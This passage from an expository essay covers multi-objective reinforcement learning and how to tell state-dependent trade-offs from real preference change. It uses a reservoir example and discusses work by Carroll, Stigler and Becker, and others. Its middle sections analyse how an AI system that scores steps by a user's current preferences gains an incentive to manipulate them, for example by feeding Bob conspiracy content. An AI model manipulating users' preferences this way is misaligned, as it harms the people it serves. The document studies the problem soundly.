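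To solve this, the agent needs to know how far each objective's weight has fallen since the start, as well as the accrued totals. Pitis records this by adding one number per objective to the state. In the example, the weights after one day are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. On the second day, playing for another day and then working is worth 2.68, while working at once is worth 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan.

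The drawback is that the agent then follows the first day's preferences on all later days, so Pitis also proposes letting their influence fade. In one example, the preferences shift towards occasional play over ten steps. Under one setting, the agent plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. This is worth 3.105 by the first day's preferences, compared with 3.200 for working forever after one day of play.

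### Computing a policy

Even with a suitable reward, the agent has to plan for many possible combinations of totals. Peng and colleagues give an example in which utility is the product of two objectives and the agent can choose between future rewards of (1,1) and (10,0). Considered alone, (1,1) is better because its product is 1 and the product of (10,0) is 0. But if the agent has already accrued (0,10), choosing (1,1) gives a final product of 11 and choosing (10,0) gives 100.

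Their method, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), works backwards from the end of the episode. With no steps left, the value of a situation is the utility of its accrued totals. With t steps left, it is

V(s, R, t) = the highest average of V(s′, R + r, t − 1) over the available actions,

where s is the state of the environment, R the accrued reward, r the reward for the next step and s′ the next state. Discounting, if used, scales r according to the time that has passed. To keep the number of cases finite, RAVI rounds the accrued totals down to points on a grid.

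Peng and colleagues proved that a fine enough grid brings the result within any chosen distance of the best possible expected scalarised return. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of objectives. A grid with 100 points per objective has 10,000 combinations for two objectives and 10 billion for five. The proof assumes that rewards are deterministic, though movements between states may be random, and that a small change in totals never causes a large change in utility.

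The reservoir function breaks this last condition near its limit of 10, where the logarithm falls without bound. In one example, Peng and colleagues use ln(x + 1) instead of ln x to avoid the same problem at zero. A similar change to the reservoir function would lower the exchange rate near the limit, so the designer would have to approve it.

They tested RAVI on a simulated taxi that had to balance rides between queues of passengers, with each queue as a separate objective. The table compares RAVI's average utility per episode with that of the best of the four other methods. Linear weighting, one of the four, scored zero in every case shown.

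| Number of queues | Geometric mean: RAVI | Geometric mean: best other | Minimum: RAVI | Minimum: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 6.41 | 3.00 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 3.46 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.60 | 1.70 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 | 1.70 | 0.00 |

RAVI did better in every case except the minimum function with two or three queues. No method can beat the true optimum on average, so RAVI probably fell short of the optimum in those cases. RAVI's guarantee did not apply, because Peng and colleagues used a coarser grid than the proof requires.

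### Effects on several timescales

Smith and colleagues' curved function lost its advantage in BreakableBottles when they applied it to each reward separately. But for some tasks, applying the utility at each step is correct. Mertens and colleagues give the example of exposure to a toxic substance, which can do harm through a single large dose, the total over a month or the average over years. Utility per step fits the single dose, expected scalarised return fits the monthly total, and scalarised expected return fits the long-term average.

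In the simulation, three workers share three tasks for 30 days. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by (1 − skill), plus random variation. The skill levels are 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2, and the toxicities are 70, 25 and 10. Harm rises steeply around 25 units a day or 400 a month.

If the most skilled worker always does the most toxic task and the least skilled the least toxic, the daily doses are 17.5, 10 and 8, before random variation. All three are below the daily threshold, but the most skilled worker receives 525 units over the month. The agent trained on utility per step mostly kept to this assignment. The agent trained on expected scalarised return rotated the workers, which kept their monthly totals near 400, but their daily doses sometimes exceeded the threshold.

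Under scalarised expected return, the agent protected the two more skilled workers at the expense of the third. An agent that combined all three timescales gave the least skilled worker the most toxic task even more often, at an average dose of 56 units a day. Mertens and colleagues take this as a sign that the work is too hazardous for three people, though they also suggest that combining the utilities may let the agent neglect one of them. They used a different learning algorithm for each criterion, so some of the differences may come from the algorithms, and they repeated each experiment only three times.

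### Asking for a curve instead of a pair of weights

All these methods need the designer's utility function. For a linear weighting of two objectives, a single exchange rate determines the weights. For a nonlinear utility, the designer must give exchange rates in several states, but the engineer doesn't have to refit the weights whenever the reservoir level changes.

Suppose the engineer knows that the reservoir function has the form ln e + a ln(w − L), but doesn't know a or the limit, L. With 20 units of electricity, the exchange rate is 20a/(w − L). A rate of 1 at a level of 50 fits both a = 2 with L = 10 and a = 2.5 with L = 0. At a level of 14, the first pair gives a rate of 10 and the second about 3.6. If the designer also gives a rate of 2 at a level of 30, only a = 2 and L = 10 fit both answers. A third answer can test whether the form is right.

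Small errors matter most near the limit. If the designer gives a rate of 1.8 at a level of 30 instead of 2, the fit becomes a = 2.25 and L = 5. The predicted rate at 14 falls from 10 to 5, and the controller would treat a level of 8 as usable, even though the town's supply fails below 10. The engineer should ask directly about levels such as 14, even if the reservoir rarely falls that low, and should ask about changes in electricity as well as water.

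Designers may find it easier to choose between two options than to state a rate. For example, a designer who prefers 14 units of electricity and 15 of water to 20 of electricity and 14 of water would give up at least 6 units of electricity for the extra unit of water. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes how to turn such choices into constraints on the utility function, fit a function that satisfies them, and check it against further choices.

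*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) reports that asking users to rank options or sort them into groups approximated the utility function better than asking about pairs, especially when the answers were noisy. The method was designed to find the user's best option, so it didn't need to map the whole curve. An engineer who needs to know the curve near a limit has to include questions about that region.

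For expected scalarised return, the engineer also needs to ask about gambles, because the logarithmic reservoir function and e(w − 10)² give the same exchange rates. For example, the engineer could ask which certain level is as good as an even chance of 11 or 89, with electricity unchanged. The answer would be about 18.9 under the logarithmic function and about 65.9 under the other.

*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) presents a method that uses earlier answers to choose each new comparison. The method assumes that the person has a single true utility function and answers without error. If the designer's preferences change partway through the questions, the engineer will fit one curve to answers from two utility functions.

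## What it means for the preferences themselves to change

A preference change occurs when the designer ranks the same options differently at two times, in the same fully described state. Suppose the reservoir controller has 20 units of electricity and 50 of water, and the turbines can produce 1.5 units of electricity for each unit of water released. With a = 2, the designer's exchange rate is 1, so they accept the trade. Some months later the controller has the same amounts of electricity and water, but a is now 4. The exchange rate is 4 × 20/40 = 2, so the designer refuses the same trade.

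The new coefficient changes the rate in every state. With water at 30 and electricity still at 20, the designer used to ask for 2 units of electricity per unit of water and now asks for 4. If a moves gradually from 2 to 4 over months or years, the change is a preference drift.

The state must be fully described before a different exchange rate can be taken as a change in preferences. Suppose the town lowers its intake pipe, so that the supply now fails below a level of 5 instead of 10. With 20 units of electricity and 50 of water, and a still at 2, the exchange rate falls from 1 to about 0.9. An engineer who records only electricity and water would find two different rates in what looks like the same state, and might conclude that the designer's preferences had changed. But the designer still cares as much as before about electricity and a secure supply. The rate changed because the pipe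 was lowered, and the engineer's description of the state left out the pipe's height.

Perhaps every apparent change in preferences can be explained by a variable missing from the model. Some economists have argued something close to this, and their argument is easier to judge with a model that allows preferences to change.

### A model of changing preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from the standard model of a reinforcement-learning agent, the Markov decision process, in which a single reward function scores every step. They add the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates a step, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change the cognitive state as well as the outside world.

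Each of these reward functions can score any step, including one that occurs while the person is in a different cognitive state. The model can therefore represent someone who objects now to a treatment they would welcome after being manipulated. Carroll and colleagues suggest it could also describe a group whose combined preferences change, which matters when the designer is a government or a company.

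A policy is optimal for a cognitive state if it has the highest expected total reward when that state's reward function scores every step. A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for all the cognitive states the person could reach.

The reservoir designer can create such a problem. If the turbines produce 1.5 units of electricity per unit of water, the best policy is to release about 4.4 units of water when a = 2 and none when a = 4. But a preference change doesn't always cause ambiguity. Suppose the only choice is whether to release one unit of water. With either value of a, the designer releases it if it would produce 2.5 units of electricity and keeps it if it would produce only 0.8.

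### Judging by current or initial preferences

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. At each step, the system either shows him this content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or does nothing, which returns him to his original outlook or leaves him there. Under Bob's original preferences, each step with the content is worth −100 and each step without it is worth 10. Under his preferences as a conspiracy theorist, those values are 100 and −100.

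The table gives the totals over ten steps if Bob begins with his original outlook.

| Preferences used to judge each step | Always show the content | Never show it |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | −1,000 | 100 |
| Bob's preferences as a conspiracy theorist | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| The preferences Bob has at that step | 800 | 100 |

The problem is normatively ambiguous, because the two sets of preferences favour opposite policies. A seemingly fair compromise, judging each step by the preferences Bob has at the time, favours converting him if there are enough steps. Converting him scores −100 on the first step and 100 on each later step, because he then likes what he sees. Over two steps, converting him totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20, but over three the totals are 100 and 30. A system that judges by current preferences can therefore have an incentive to change them.

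This result also depends on comparing numbers that belong to different preferences. Dividing all the conspiracy theorist's values by 10 doesn't change how he ranks policies. But each step with the content is then worth 10 to him, no more than a step without it is worth to the original Bob, so converting him would never make up for the initial loss of 100. To add up rewards across a preference change, someone has to decide how the units compare, and the preferences themselves don't settle that. Carroll and colleagues note that this kind of comparison is contested, and that if each version of Bob could choose his numbers so that his preferences won, the numbers would grow without end.

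Judging by initial preferences gives a better result for Bob only because the engineer asks him before his outlook changes. If the engineer first asks him when he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and if he recovers by chance, it will try to convert him back. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar risk with a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought.

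A person's initial preferences can even favour changing that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An assistant that follows this ambition encourages him to write. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it, rating it −10 per step, but the assistant continues because it still scores every step by his original ambition.

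Carroll and colleagues challenge the idea that a better formula could choose the right preferences in each case with a second story that has exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once energised, she wants them, even for times when she will be tired. Many people would side with Bob's original preferences but with Diana's energised ones. If those people are right, no formula that uses only the states, actions and rewards can give the right answer in both cases. Carroll and colleagues accept the objection that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different, but they doubt that anyone could list every such detail and get people to put a number on it.

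### Stigler and Becker's case for stable preferences

The best-known argument against explaining behaviour by preference change is Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). Economists had often stopped inquiring when they reached a difference in tastes, and left it to psychologists to explain. Stigler and Becker propose to assume that tastes are stable over time and similar between people, and to keep looking for differences in prices and incomes that could explain the behaviour. They interpret both broadly. In their account, people use market goods, time and skill to produce the things they ultimately want, and the cost of producing these things can change even if market prices don't.

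Stigler and Becker's main example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a person hears, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. They answer that the listener wants appreciation, which takes time and musical skill to produce. Skill grows with past listening and education. As it grows, each unit of appreciation takes less time to produce, so the listener consumes more of it.

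A simplified version shows what happens to the exchange rates. Suppose a listener's utility for a week is

u = 4√M + z,

where M is appreciation and z is hours spent on other things. Each hour of listening yields k units of appreciation, and k rises from 1 to 4 with practice. If t is the number of hours spent listening, then M = kt, and the listener would give up

2√(k/t) hours of other activities per extra hour of listening.

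With k = 1, this rate is 1 at four hours of listening. The listener stops there, because each extra hour of listening takes an hour from something else. With k = 4, the rate at four hours is 2, and the listener continues to 16 hours. Anyone who records only how the listener spends the week will find that the exchange rate at four hours has doubled. Yet the rate between appreciation and other activities is 2/√M in both cases. The utility function hasn't changed, but a unit of appreciation now takes a quarter of an hour to produce instead of a full hour.

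In the full model, the beginner also counts the time that today's practice will save later, which is a reason to listen more when young. Listening time rises with skill only if demand for appreciation is elastic, meaning that a fall in the time each unit takes brings a more than proportional rise in consumption. If the utility function were 4 ln M + z, for example, the listener would spend four hours at any level of skill.

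For harmful addictions, Stigler and Becker reverse the effect of past consumption. A heroin user wants euphoria, and past euphoria makes further euphoria more expensive to produce. Suppose a unit of euphoria comes to require two doses instead of one, and the user cuts back from 10 units to 8. Heroin use then rises from 10 doses to 16. Use rises like this whenever demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that consumption falls proportionally less than the cost rises. On this account, inelastic demand causes addiction, while the usual view is that addiction makes demand inelastic. A tax should therefore reduce the use of harmful addictive goods only slightly, and the use of beneficial ones by more.

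Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, developed the idea further by putting past consumption directly into the utility function. Utility at each moment depends on current consumption of the addictive good, consumption of everything else, and a stock that records past use. In the simplest case,

change in stock = current consumption − decay rate × stock.

Someone who smokes 10 cigarettes a day, and whose stock of past smoking decays by 20% a day, ends up with a stock of 50. Past smoking can make another cigarette more valuable while making any given amount of smoking less satisfying. The smoker's exchange rate between cigarettes and money therefore changes with the stock, even though the function stays fixed. If two people have the same function but one starts just below a critical stock and the other just above it, the first may quit entirely while the second smokes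 more and more.

The strength of this approach is that it discourages people from explaining behavior by a change in tastes. Stigler and Becker complain that economists used such explanations to hide failures of analysis, since a change in tastes can account for anything. Explaining behavior by a missing variable, such as musical skill, leads to predictions that could turn out to be wrong. An engineer has the same reason to check the intake pipe before altering the designer's utility function.

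### Whether a richer state can replace every change

The usual objection to Stigler and Becker is that they rule out preference change by definition. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, argues that whether preferences are stable is, strictly speaking, a matter of definition. Whenever behaviour changes, an economist can look for something else that changed at the same time and add it to the utility function. If nothing turns up, the economist can assume that the missing factor is unobservable. Jacobs's prime example is the skill in Stigler and Becker's model. With a complicated enough function, stable preferences can account for any sequence of choices after the fact. The charge that changing tastes can explain anything, and so explain nothing, therefore applies to stable tastes too.

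The reservoir shows how easy the rewriting is. Suppose the designer's coefficient was 2 until the end of May and has been 4 since. An engineer can add the date, d, to the state and write

u(e, w, d) = ln e + a(d) ln(w − 10),

where a(d) is 2 before 1 June and 4 afterwards. This is one fixed function, and by construction the designer's preferences never change. But it gives no reason for the increase and no way to predict the coefficient for next year.

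Other additions to the state are more useful. Jacobs remarks that nobody would be surprised if a person's exchange rate between ice cream and winter boots changed from January to July while prices and income stayed the same. Adding the temperature to the state explains this change and predicts next January's choices. Adding musical skill could also explain and predict choices if someone measured it separately, for example with a listening test. Stigler and Becker concede that their hypothesis is in one sense "trivial", because it only tells economists to apply their standard methods as widely as possible. They defend it as a challenge to keep looking for explanations, and that search can succeed in some cases and fail in others.

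Even a variable that predicts well may not show which preferences the controller should serve. Suppose the value of a doubles whenever the designer reads alarming reports about drought, whether or not the reports are true. An engineer who counts the reports can predict the exchange rate accurately and still not know whether the controller should hold back more water after a false report.

Carroll and colleagues make this point precise with a theorem. Suppose someone has chosen a rule that scores every possible history, meaning the whole sequence of outside states, cognitive states and actions. Then there is always an ordinary problem, with a single fixed reward function, that has exactly the same optimal policies.

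The proof constructs the problem directly:

1. Let the new state at each step contain the entire history so far, including every past cognitive state.
2. Pay a reward of zero at every step except the last.
3. At the last step, pay the score that the chosen rule gives to the complete history.

Each history then earns the same total as before, so each policy has the same expected score and the same policies are best. The construction extends the method of adding accrued reward to an agent's state so that the agent can follow a nonlinear utility. Recording everything can require many states, since ten steps with two actions each already allow 1,024 different histories for Bob. Some rules need much less information. For example, an agent that judges each step by current preferences needs only the current cognitive state.

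The theorem applies once someone has chosen a rule for scoring histories, and it holds whichever rule they choose. Judging by Bob's original preferences gives a function that scores showing him conspiracy content at −100 in every cognitive state. Judging by his current preferences gives a function that scores it at −100 if he has his original outlook and 100 if he is a conspiracy theorist. Both are fixed preferences over the richer state, but over ten steps the first favours leaving Bob alone and the second favours converting him.

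An engineer who adds the cognitive state to the model may therefore make this choice without noticing. Carroll and colleagues observe that, on the most natural reading of such a model, each step is scored by the cognitive state at that step, which amounts to judging by current preferences. If the engineer instead leaves the scoring open, the original question remains. Even if Stigler and Becker are right that a fixed function can describe how people behave, someone would still have to decide which of a person's successive judgements an AI system should follow.

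### Satiation, habit and mood

In some everyday cases it is unclear whether the state or the preferences have changed. Keramati and Gutkin treat an animal's hunger as part of its state. But Carroll and colleagues cite 2003 work in which the economist George Loewenstein and others list satiation as a source of preference change, along with habit, bodily urges, growing up and social influence.

Carroll and colleagues lean towards not counting satiation as a change in preferences, since a person who doesn't want an assistant to serve breakfast straight after breakfast has hardly revised their values. They take the same view when someone changes their mind about what a system should do only because of new information about the world. But in practice, engineers infer a person's reward function from choices or ratings, and the usual methods don't separate preferences from appetite, belief and emotion,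 so a change in any of these can appear as a change in the reward function. Carroll and colleagues therefore speak of cognitive states instead of preferences and leave open which changes count as changes in preferences.

Habit is also open to several readings. Stigler and Becker explain some habits as a way to save effort. Consider a shopper who finds the best price for a €20 item by spending €10 worth of time. Suppose that price then rises by 1% with each purchase, so that the shopper must eventually search again. Their approximate formula for the best number of purchases between searches is

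√(2 × cost of a search/(price × rate of increase)) = √(20/0.2) = 10.

The shopper goes back to the same seller ten times without any change in taste, though this could look like a growing fondness for that seller. Stigler and Becker similarly argue that older people adapt less than younger ones to a lasting change in their surroundings because they have fewer years left to benefit from learning new skills. But a habit that begins as a way to save effort may end with the person valuing the familiar option for itself. The shopper would then stay even if search costs fell to zero, so those costs would no longer explain the choice.

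Mood is harder still, because it can change within minutes. Becker and Murphy consider the objection that an addict's preferences shift with mood, and reply that most addictions fit a model of forward-looking choice with stable preferences. In their account, a divorce or job loss raises tension and affects demand for the addictive good. Diana's tiredness could similarly be included in the model's state. But her view of what the trainer should do when she is tired depends on whether she is tired or energised when asked, and recording her tiredness doesn't resolve that disagreement.

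People sometimes change their answer to a question even though neither the circumstances nor their preferences have changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and expected years of life gained. Six comparisons came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were less consistent when each patient had several features in their favour.

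A tired participant might pick the other patient in a close case without having changed their moral view. Taken literally, the definition of preference change would still count every such reversal, since the options and the described state were identical. The definition therefore has to apply to how a person ranks the options generally, and one answer is only imperfect evidence of that. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, and found that the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Random lapses alone would reduce agreement between neighbouring sessions as much as between distant ones, so something more lasting had probably changed in at least some participants. Some came to rely on fewer features, which could reflect a more settled view or a loss of interest in the task.

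### Asking the designer beforehand

An engineer needs a way to classify a shift in the exchange rate without first settling what a preference is. One working criterion is whether the designer, asked beforehand, would have endorsed the later rate for the later state. If so, the shift counts as state-dependence, and if the designer would have rejected that rate, it counts as a preference change.

Drawing the line here is useful in practice because one utility function can represent the designer's earlier and later judgements about a state if they agree, so the engineer need not choose between them. If they disagree, adding information to the state will not remove the disagreement.

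The criterion gives the expected answers for the reservoir. With 20 units of electricity, 50 of water and a = 2, the designer states a rate of 1. They also say that the controller should use a rate of 2 if the water level falls to 30. If the level then falls to 30 and they state 2, the shift is state-dependence. If they state 2 while the level is still 50, their preferences have changed. If they state 4 at a level of 30, both have happened. The lower level accounts for the increase from 1 to 2, which they endorsed in advance, and a preference change accounts for the increase from 2 to 4.

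The question has to call for a judgement rather than a forecast. Bob may correctly predict that he would enjoy conspiracy theories after a few weeks of reading them, and still not want the system to show them to him then. His later exchange rate therefore reflects a change in his preferences, even though he foresaw it.

The criterion also separates cases that have the same bodily cause. A hungry person will usually agree in advance that nobody should serve them a second breakfast once they have eaten, so satiation after a meal is state-dependence. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later asks it to order fast food. Hunger may explain her request, but she rejected it in advance, so under the criterion her preferences have changed.

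Habits can involve either state-dependence or a change in preferences. A beginner who takes up music in the hope of enjoying it more will probably endorse spending 16 hours a week on it once each hour yields four times as much. If the utility function is fixed and the beginner understands it, what they endorse in advance has to match what they later choose. The same holds for a forward-looking addict of the kind Becker and Murphy describe. It does not hold for someone who says, before ever trying heroin, that they should not have more of it even if they come to crave it. Two people could therefore have the same pattern of drug use even though only one of them has undergone a preference change and the other's use reflects state-dependence.

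The criterion classifies both Bob's and Diana's cases as preference changes. The tired Diana rejects the nudges that the energised Diana wants, and the energised Diana rejects the tired Diana's wish for peace. This result is consistent with the two stories having the same mathematical structure. The criterion identifies a disagreement but doesn't determine which side should prevail, so people can still side with the original Bob and the energised Diana.

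Philosophers have proposed related tests for whether it is acceptable to nudge someone towards a choice. As Carroll and colleagues report, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein (2019) ask whether the person judges themselves better off afterwards. Richard Pettigrew (2022) objects that a manipulative nudge could pass this test by changing the person's preferences, so he requires their approval both before and after the nudge. Asking beforehand avoids relying on preferences that the nudge produced, but it doesn't help if someone had already manipulated the designer.

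New information causes a different difficulty. Suppose the designer believes that the town's supply fails below 10 and endorses a rate of 2 for a level of 30. The designer then learns that the supply fails below 20 and raises the rate to 4. The new rate differs from the earlier answer, although only a belief has changed. The engineer can avoid this by including the relevant facts in the question, for example by asking for the rate at a level of 30 if the supply fails below 20. With a = 2, the answer is 4, so the shift is state-dependence.

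Nobody can list every fact in advance, and asking afterwards what the designer would have said is less reliable. Jacobs notes that people may not know whether new information or new preferences changed their behaviour. They may also prefer to blame their circumstances, because this lets them still see themselves as consistent.

The question must also describe the later state without saying what the designer will want in it. Suppose an engineer asks which rate the controller should use if the designer comes to care twice as much about water. A designer who trusts their future self might answer that it should use the new rate. On that basis, every preference change would count as state-dependence, for the same reason that adding the date to the utility function removed all change. The designer has chosen a rule for scoring histories, which is to judge by whatever preferences are current. Some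 states are hard to describe without implying preferences. For example, describing Bob as a conspiracy theorist already implies a good deal about what he will want.

A designer may have no earlier judgement to find. *Constructive Alignment (2026)* argues that people construct preferences through interaction rather than merely reveal them. Someone who has never thought about a nearly empty reservoir, for example, may form a view only when the engineer asks. The criterion can still compare that view with later ones, but a mismatch may show only that the first answer was hasty. The engineer can reduce this risk by letting the designer see the consequences of each rate and reconsider before recording an answer.

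The date on which the designer is asked matters most when preferences drift. Suppose a rises by 1% a week from 2, reaching about 4 after 70 weeks. With 20 units of electricity and 50 of water, the designer's rate moves from 1 to 1.01 in the first week, a change few people could detect in their own judgement. If asked each week about the next week's rate, the designer would endorse every change. But after 70 weeks the rate is about 2, which they would have rejected at the start for the same state. The engineer therefore has to compare later rates with the designer's answers from a fixed date, because comparing them with recent answers would hide the drift.

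## Why the two are mistaken for each other

An engineer who didn't ask the designer beforehand has only a record of later answers or choices from which to work out why the exchange rate moved. Suppose the rate was 1 when there were 20 units of electricity and 50 of water, and some months later it is 2. In the reservoir example the rate is a e/(w − L), where L is the level below which the town's supply fails. The table shows four changes that would each double the rate.

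| What changed | Electricity, e | Water, w | Coefficient, a | Limit, L | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20 | 50 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| The water level fell | 20 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| The controller supplied more electricity | 40 | 50 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| The town's supply now fails at a higher level | 20 | 50 | 2 | 30 | 2 |
| The designer's preferences changed | 20 | 50 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

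Only the last row involves a change in preferences, but the new rate is 2 in all four cases. The designer's choices can also be the same whichever explanation is right. For example, if the turbines produce 1.5 units of electricity per unit of water, the designer used to accept that trade and now refuses it. A change in both circumstances and preferences can also produce the new rate. With e = 20 and L = 10, any values of a and w that satisfy w = 10 + 10a give a rate of 2, such as a = 3 and w = 40.

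### The level and the date move together

A water gauge rules out some of these explanations but may not be enough. Suppose the water level falls by one unit a week, from 50 to 30, while electricity stays at 20. Each week the engineer reads the gauge and asks for the exchange rate. A designer with the original function answers 40/(w − 10), where w is the water level, so the rate rises from 1 to 2.

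A second designer sees no lower limit and has the function ln e + a ln w, which gives a rate of 20a/w. If a always equals 2w/(w − 10), it rises from 2.5 in the first week to about 2.67 at the halfway point and 3 at the end. The second designer then gives exactly the same 21 answers as the first, even though the first designer's preferences are fixed and the second's change. More weekly answers from the same decline would not help the engineer tell them apart, because each level occurs on only one date. The engineer would need answers at the same level on two dates, or at two levels on the same date.

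Models that index preferences by time can mistake a change in circumstances for a change in preferences. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, train language models on the assumption that people's preferences drift. Their reward function depends on time, and a single discount parameter controls how heavily the training weights data from different dates. If the prompts in such data didn't mention the reservoir level, a change in people's choices during a dry summer would look like preference drift.

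How long a shift lasts doesn't show whether preferences or circumstances changed, either. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) treats evolving preferences and changing situations together, as things a system should adapt to on different timescales, and identifies separating stable signal from passing noise as the key challenge. But a drought can keep a reservoir low for years without changing anyone's preferences, and a designer can change their mind in an afternoon.

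### The variable that matters is missing from the record

Suppose the engineer's log contains the offered rate and the designer's decision, but not the water level. The offered rate is always 1.5, and the designer accepts it when the level is 50 and refuses it when the level is 30. In a normal year the level is 50 on three days out of four, so the designer accepts 75% of the time. In a dry year it is 50 on one day in four, and acceptance falls to 25%. The designer's utility function is the same on every day of both years, but from the log they seem inconsistent within each year and seem to have come to care more about water by the dry year.

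*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) describes the general problem. Its utility functions depend on features that the learning algorithm can observe and on a "hidden context" that it can't, such as whether a user has a high or low income. The training comparisons average over the hidden context, so an algorithm that fits one ranking to them mixes different situations or different people without recording that it has done so. In *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning*, Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger (2026) similarly criticize existing methods for inferring preferences from choices, which typically produce a single estimate or miss shifts between contexts. Their method predicts a distribution of preferences from contextual features, which helps only if someone has recorded the right features.

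Everyday language adds to the confusion, because when someone chooses differently in a different situation, people readily call it a different preference. *Contrastive Learning of Preferences with a Contextual InfoNCE Loss* (2024) mentions the standard example of a diner whose choice of wine depends on the main course. A diner who always wants red with beef and white with fish has one unchanging ranking of complete meals. *Beyond Static Profiles* (2026) divides preferences into stable ones, which don't depend on context, and situational ones, which do. Under that division, the diner's taste in wine is situational even if it stays the same for life.

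Adding a variable can also hide a real difference in preferences. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, note that values and driving culture vary between regions. They suggest either a separate reward function for each region or a single one that takes the region as an input. The single function is convenient, but people in different regions still disagree about how a car should drive.

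### Linear weights turn every shift into a change of weights

A designer who works with linear weights can describe a shift only as a change in the weights. In the reservoir example, the matching weights on electricity and water move from equal to 1/3 and 2/3 when the level falls from 50 to 30, and also when the level stays at 50 and *a* rises to 4. An engineer who keeps a history of the weights will find the same entry in both cases and will naturally describe it as a change in priorities.

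This way of working is common. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Eight of the research teams explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had started with a linear reward function, then adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

Weights tuned in this way can also change because the system being trained improves. A large penalty for collisions may teach a car that drives badly not to drive at all, so engineers may start with a small penalty, which they then need to increase as the car improves. Knox and colleagues point out that the true reward function should not depend on how well the car currently drives, and suggest treating the smaller penalty as a temporary training aid. Someone reading only the list of weights would mistakenly think the designer had come to care more and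 more about safety.

### Beliefs and offered rates change choices too

Suppose the gauge sticks at 30 while the real level is 50. A designer with a = 2 who trusts the gauge will ask for 2 units of electricity per unit of water. An engineer who knows the true level will see a rate of 2 where the rate used to be 1, which looks exactly like a preference change. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) shows how to allow for such errors. Its method models a person who plans with false beliefs, or whose plans are inconsistent over time, rather than one who chooses almost optimally, and infers which preferences would have led that person to the observed choices.

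Beliefs play a similar part in *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025), which models an agent that can ask for hints while its surroundings switch between stable and volatile periods. The fitted preference for a hint is about 6.0 when the agent believes the period is volatile and about 1.0 when it believes the period is stable. The paper calls this "preference adaptation", but the model mixes two fixed sets of values in proportions that depend on the agent's beliefs.

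A change in the offered rate can also mislead an engineer. If worn turbines generate 0.8 units of electricity per unit of water instead of 1.5, a designer whose exchange rate is 1 will stop releasing water. An engineer reading the log of releases could then conclude that the designer had begun to value water more highly.

### The dispute over scalar reward

The two mechanisms also appear together in a dispute about how to build intelligent agents. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) first establish that the reward in this hypothesis is scalar. They quote Silver and colleagues' claim that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk.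 They give several reasons to keep the objectives separate, two of which concern exchange rates that move.

A brain region that helps assess value responds more strongly to food when an animal is hungry, and drinking becomes more valuable when the animal is thirsty. Vamplew and colleagues write that the brain may have something like a common currency for these drives, but that the exchange rate between the currency and each drive depends on context, which limits any account based on a single objective.

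People are unlikely to specify the right trade-offs at the first attempt, and their priorities will probably change over time, so an AI system that remains in use for years has to be able to adapt.

The argument from hunger and thirst works against fixed linear weights, which allow only one exchange rate, but not against scalar reward in general. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals receive one number at each step, yet their exchange rates between food and water vary with their deficits. A single reward can represent any fixed nonlinear utility of an episode's totals if the accrued reward is added to the state and each step's reward is the change in utility, a method *AETDICE* (2026) also uses. Vamplew and colleagues may still be right that brains keep several separate signals, but the varying value of food doesn't settle whether they do.

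They have other objections that don't depend on hunger changing an exchange rate. They note that no scalar can represent some utilities, such as those with lexicographic priorities. They also argue that pain and hunger can't share a reward signal, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. Pitis's example of work and play supports a limited version of this point, since objectives with different discount rates require extra information in the state.

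The argument from changing priorities is about what an agent can learn from its rewards. Suppose an agent receives only the average of electricity and water. An outcome with 20 units of electricity and 50 of water scores 35, and so does one with 40 and 30. If the designer then changes the weights to 1/3 and 2/3, the scores become 40 and about 33. An agent that has stored only the original scores can't work out which outcome is now better, while one that has stored electricity and water separately can recalculate at once. Vamplew and colleagues therefore have a good practical reason for separate rewards, because they let an agent adapt faster, but a scalar reward could have expressed either set of weights.

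A scalar agent can handle changes in hunger because it can experience both hunger and fullness during training and learn how each affects the reward. But if the designer's priorities change, the new utility function may be one the agent was never trained on.

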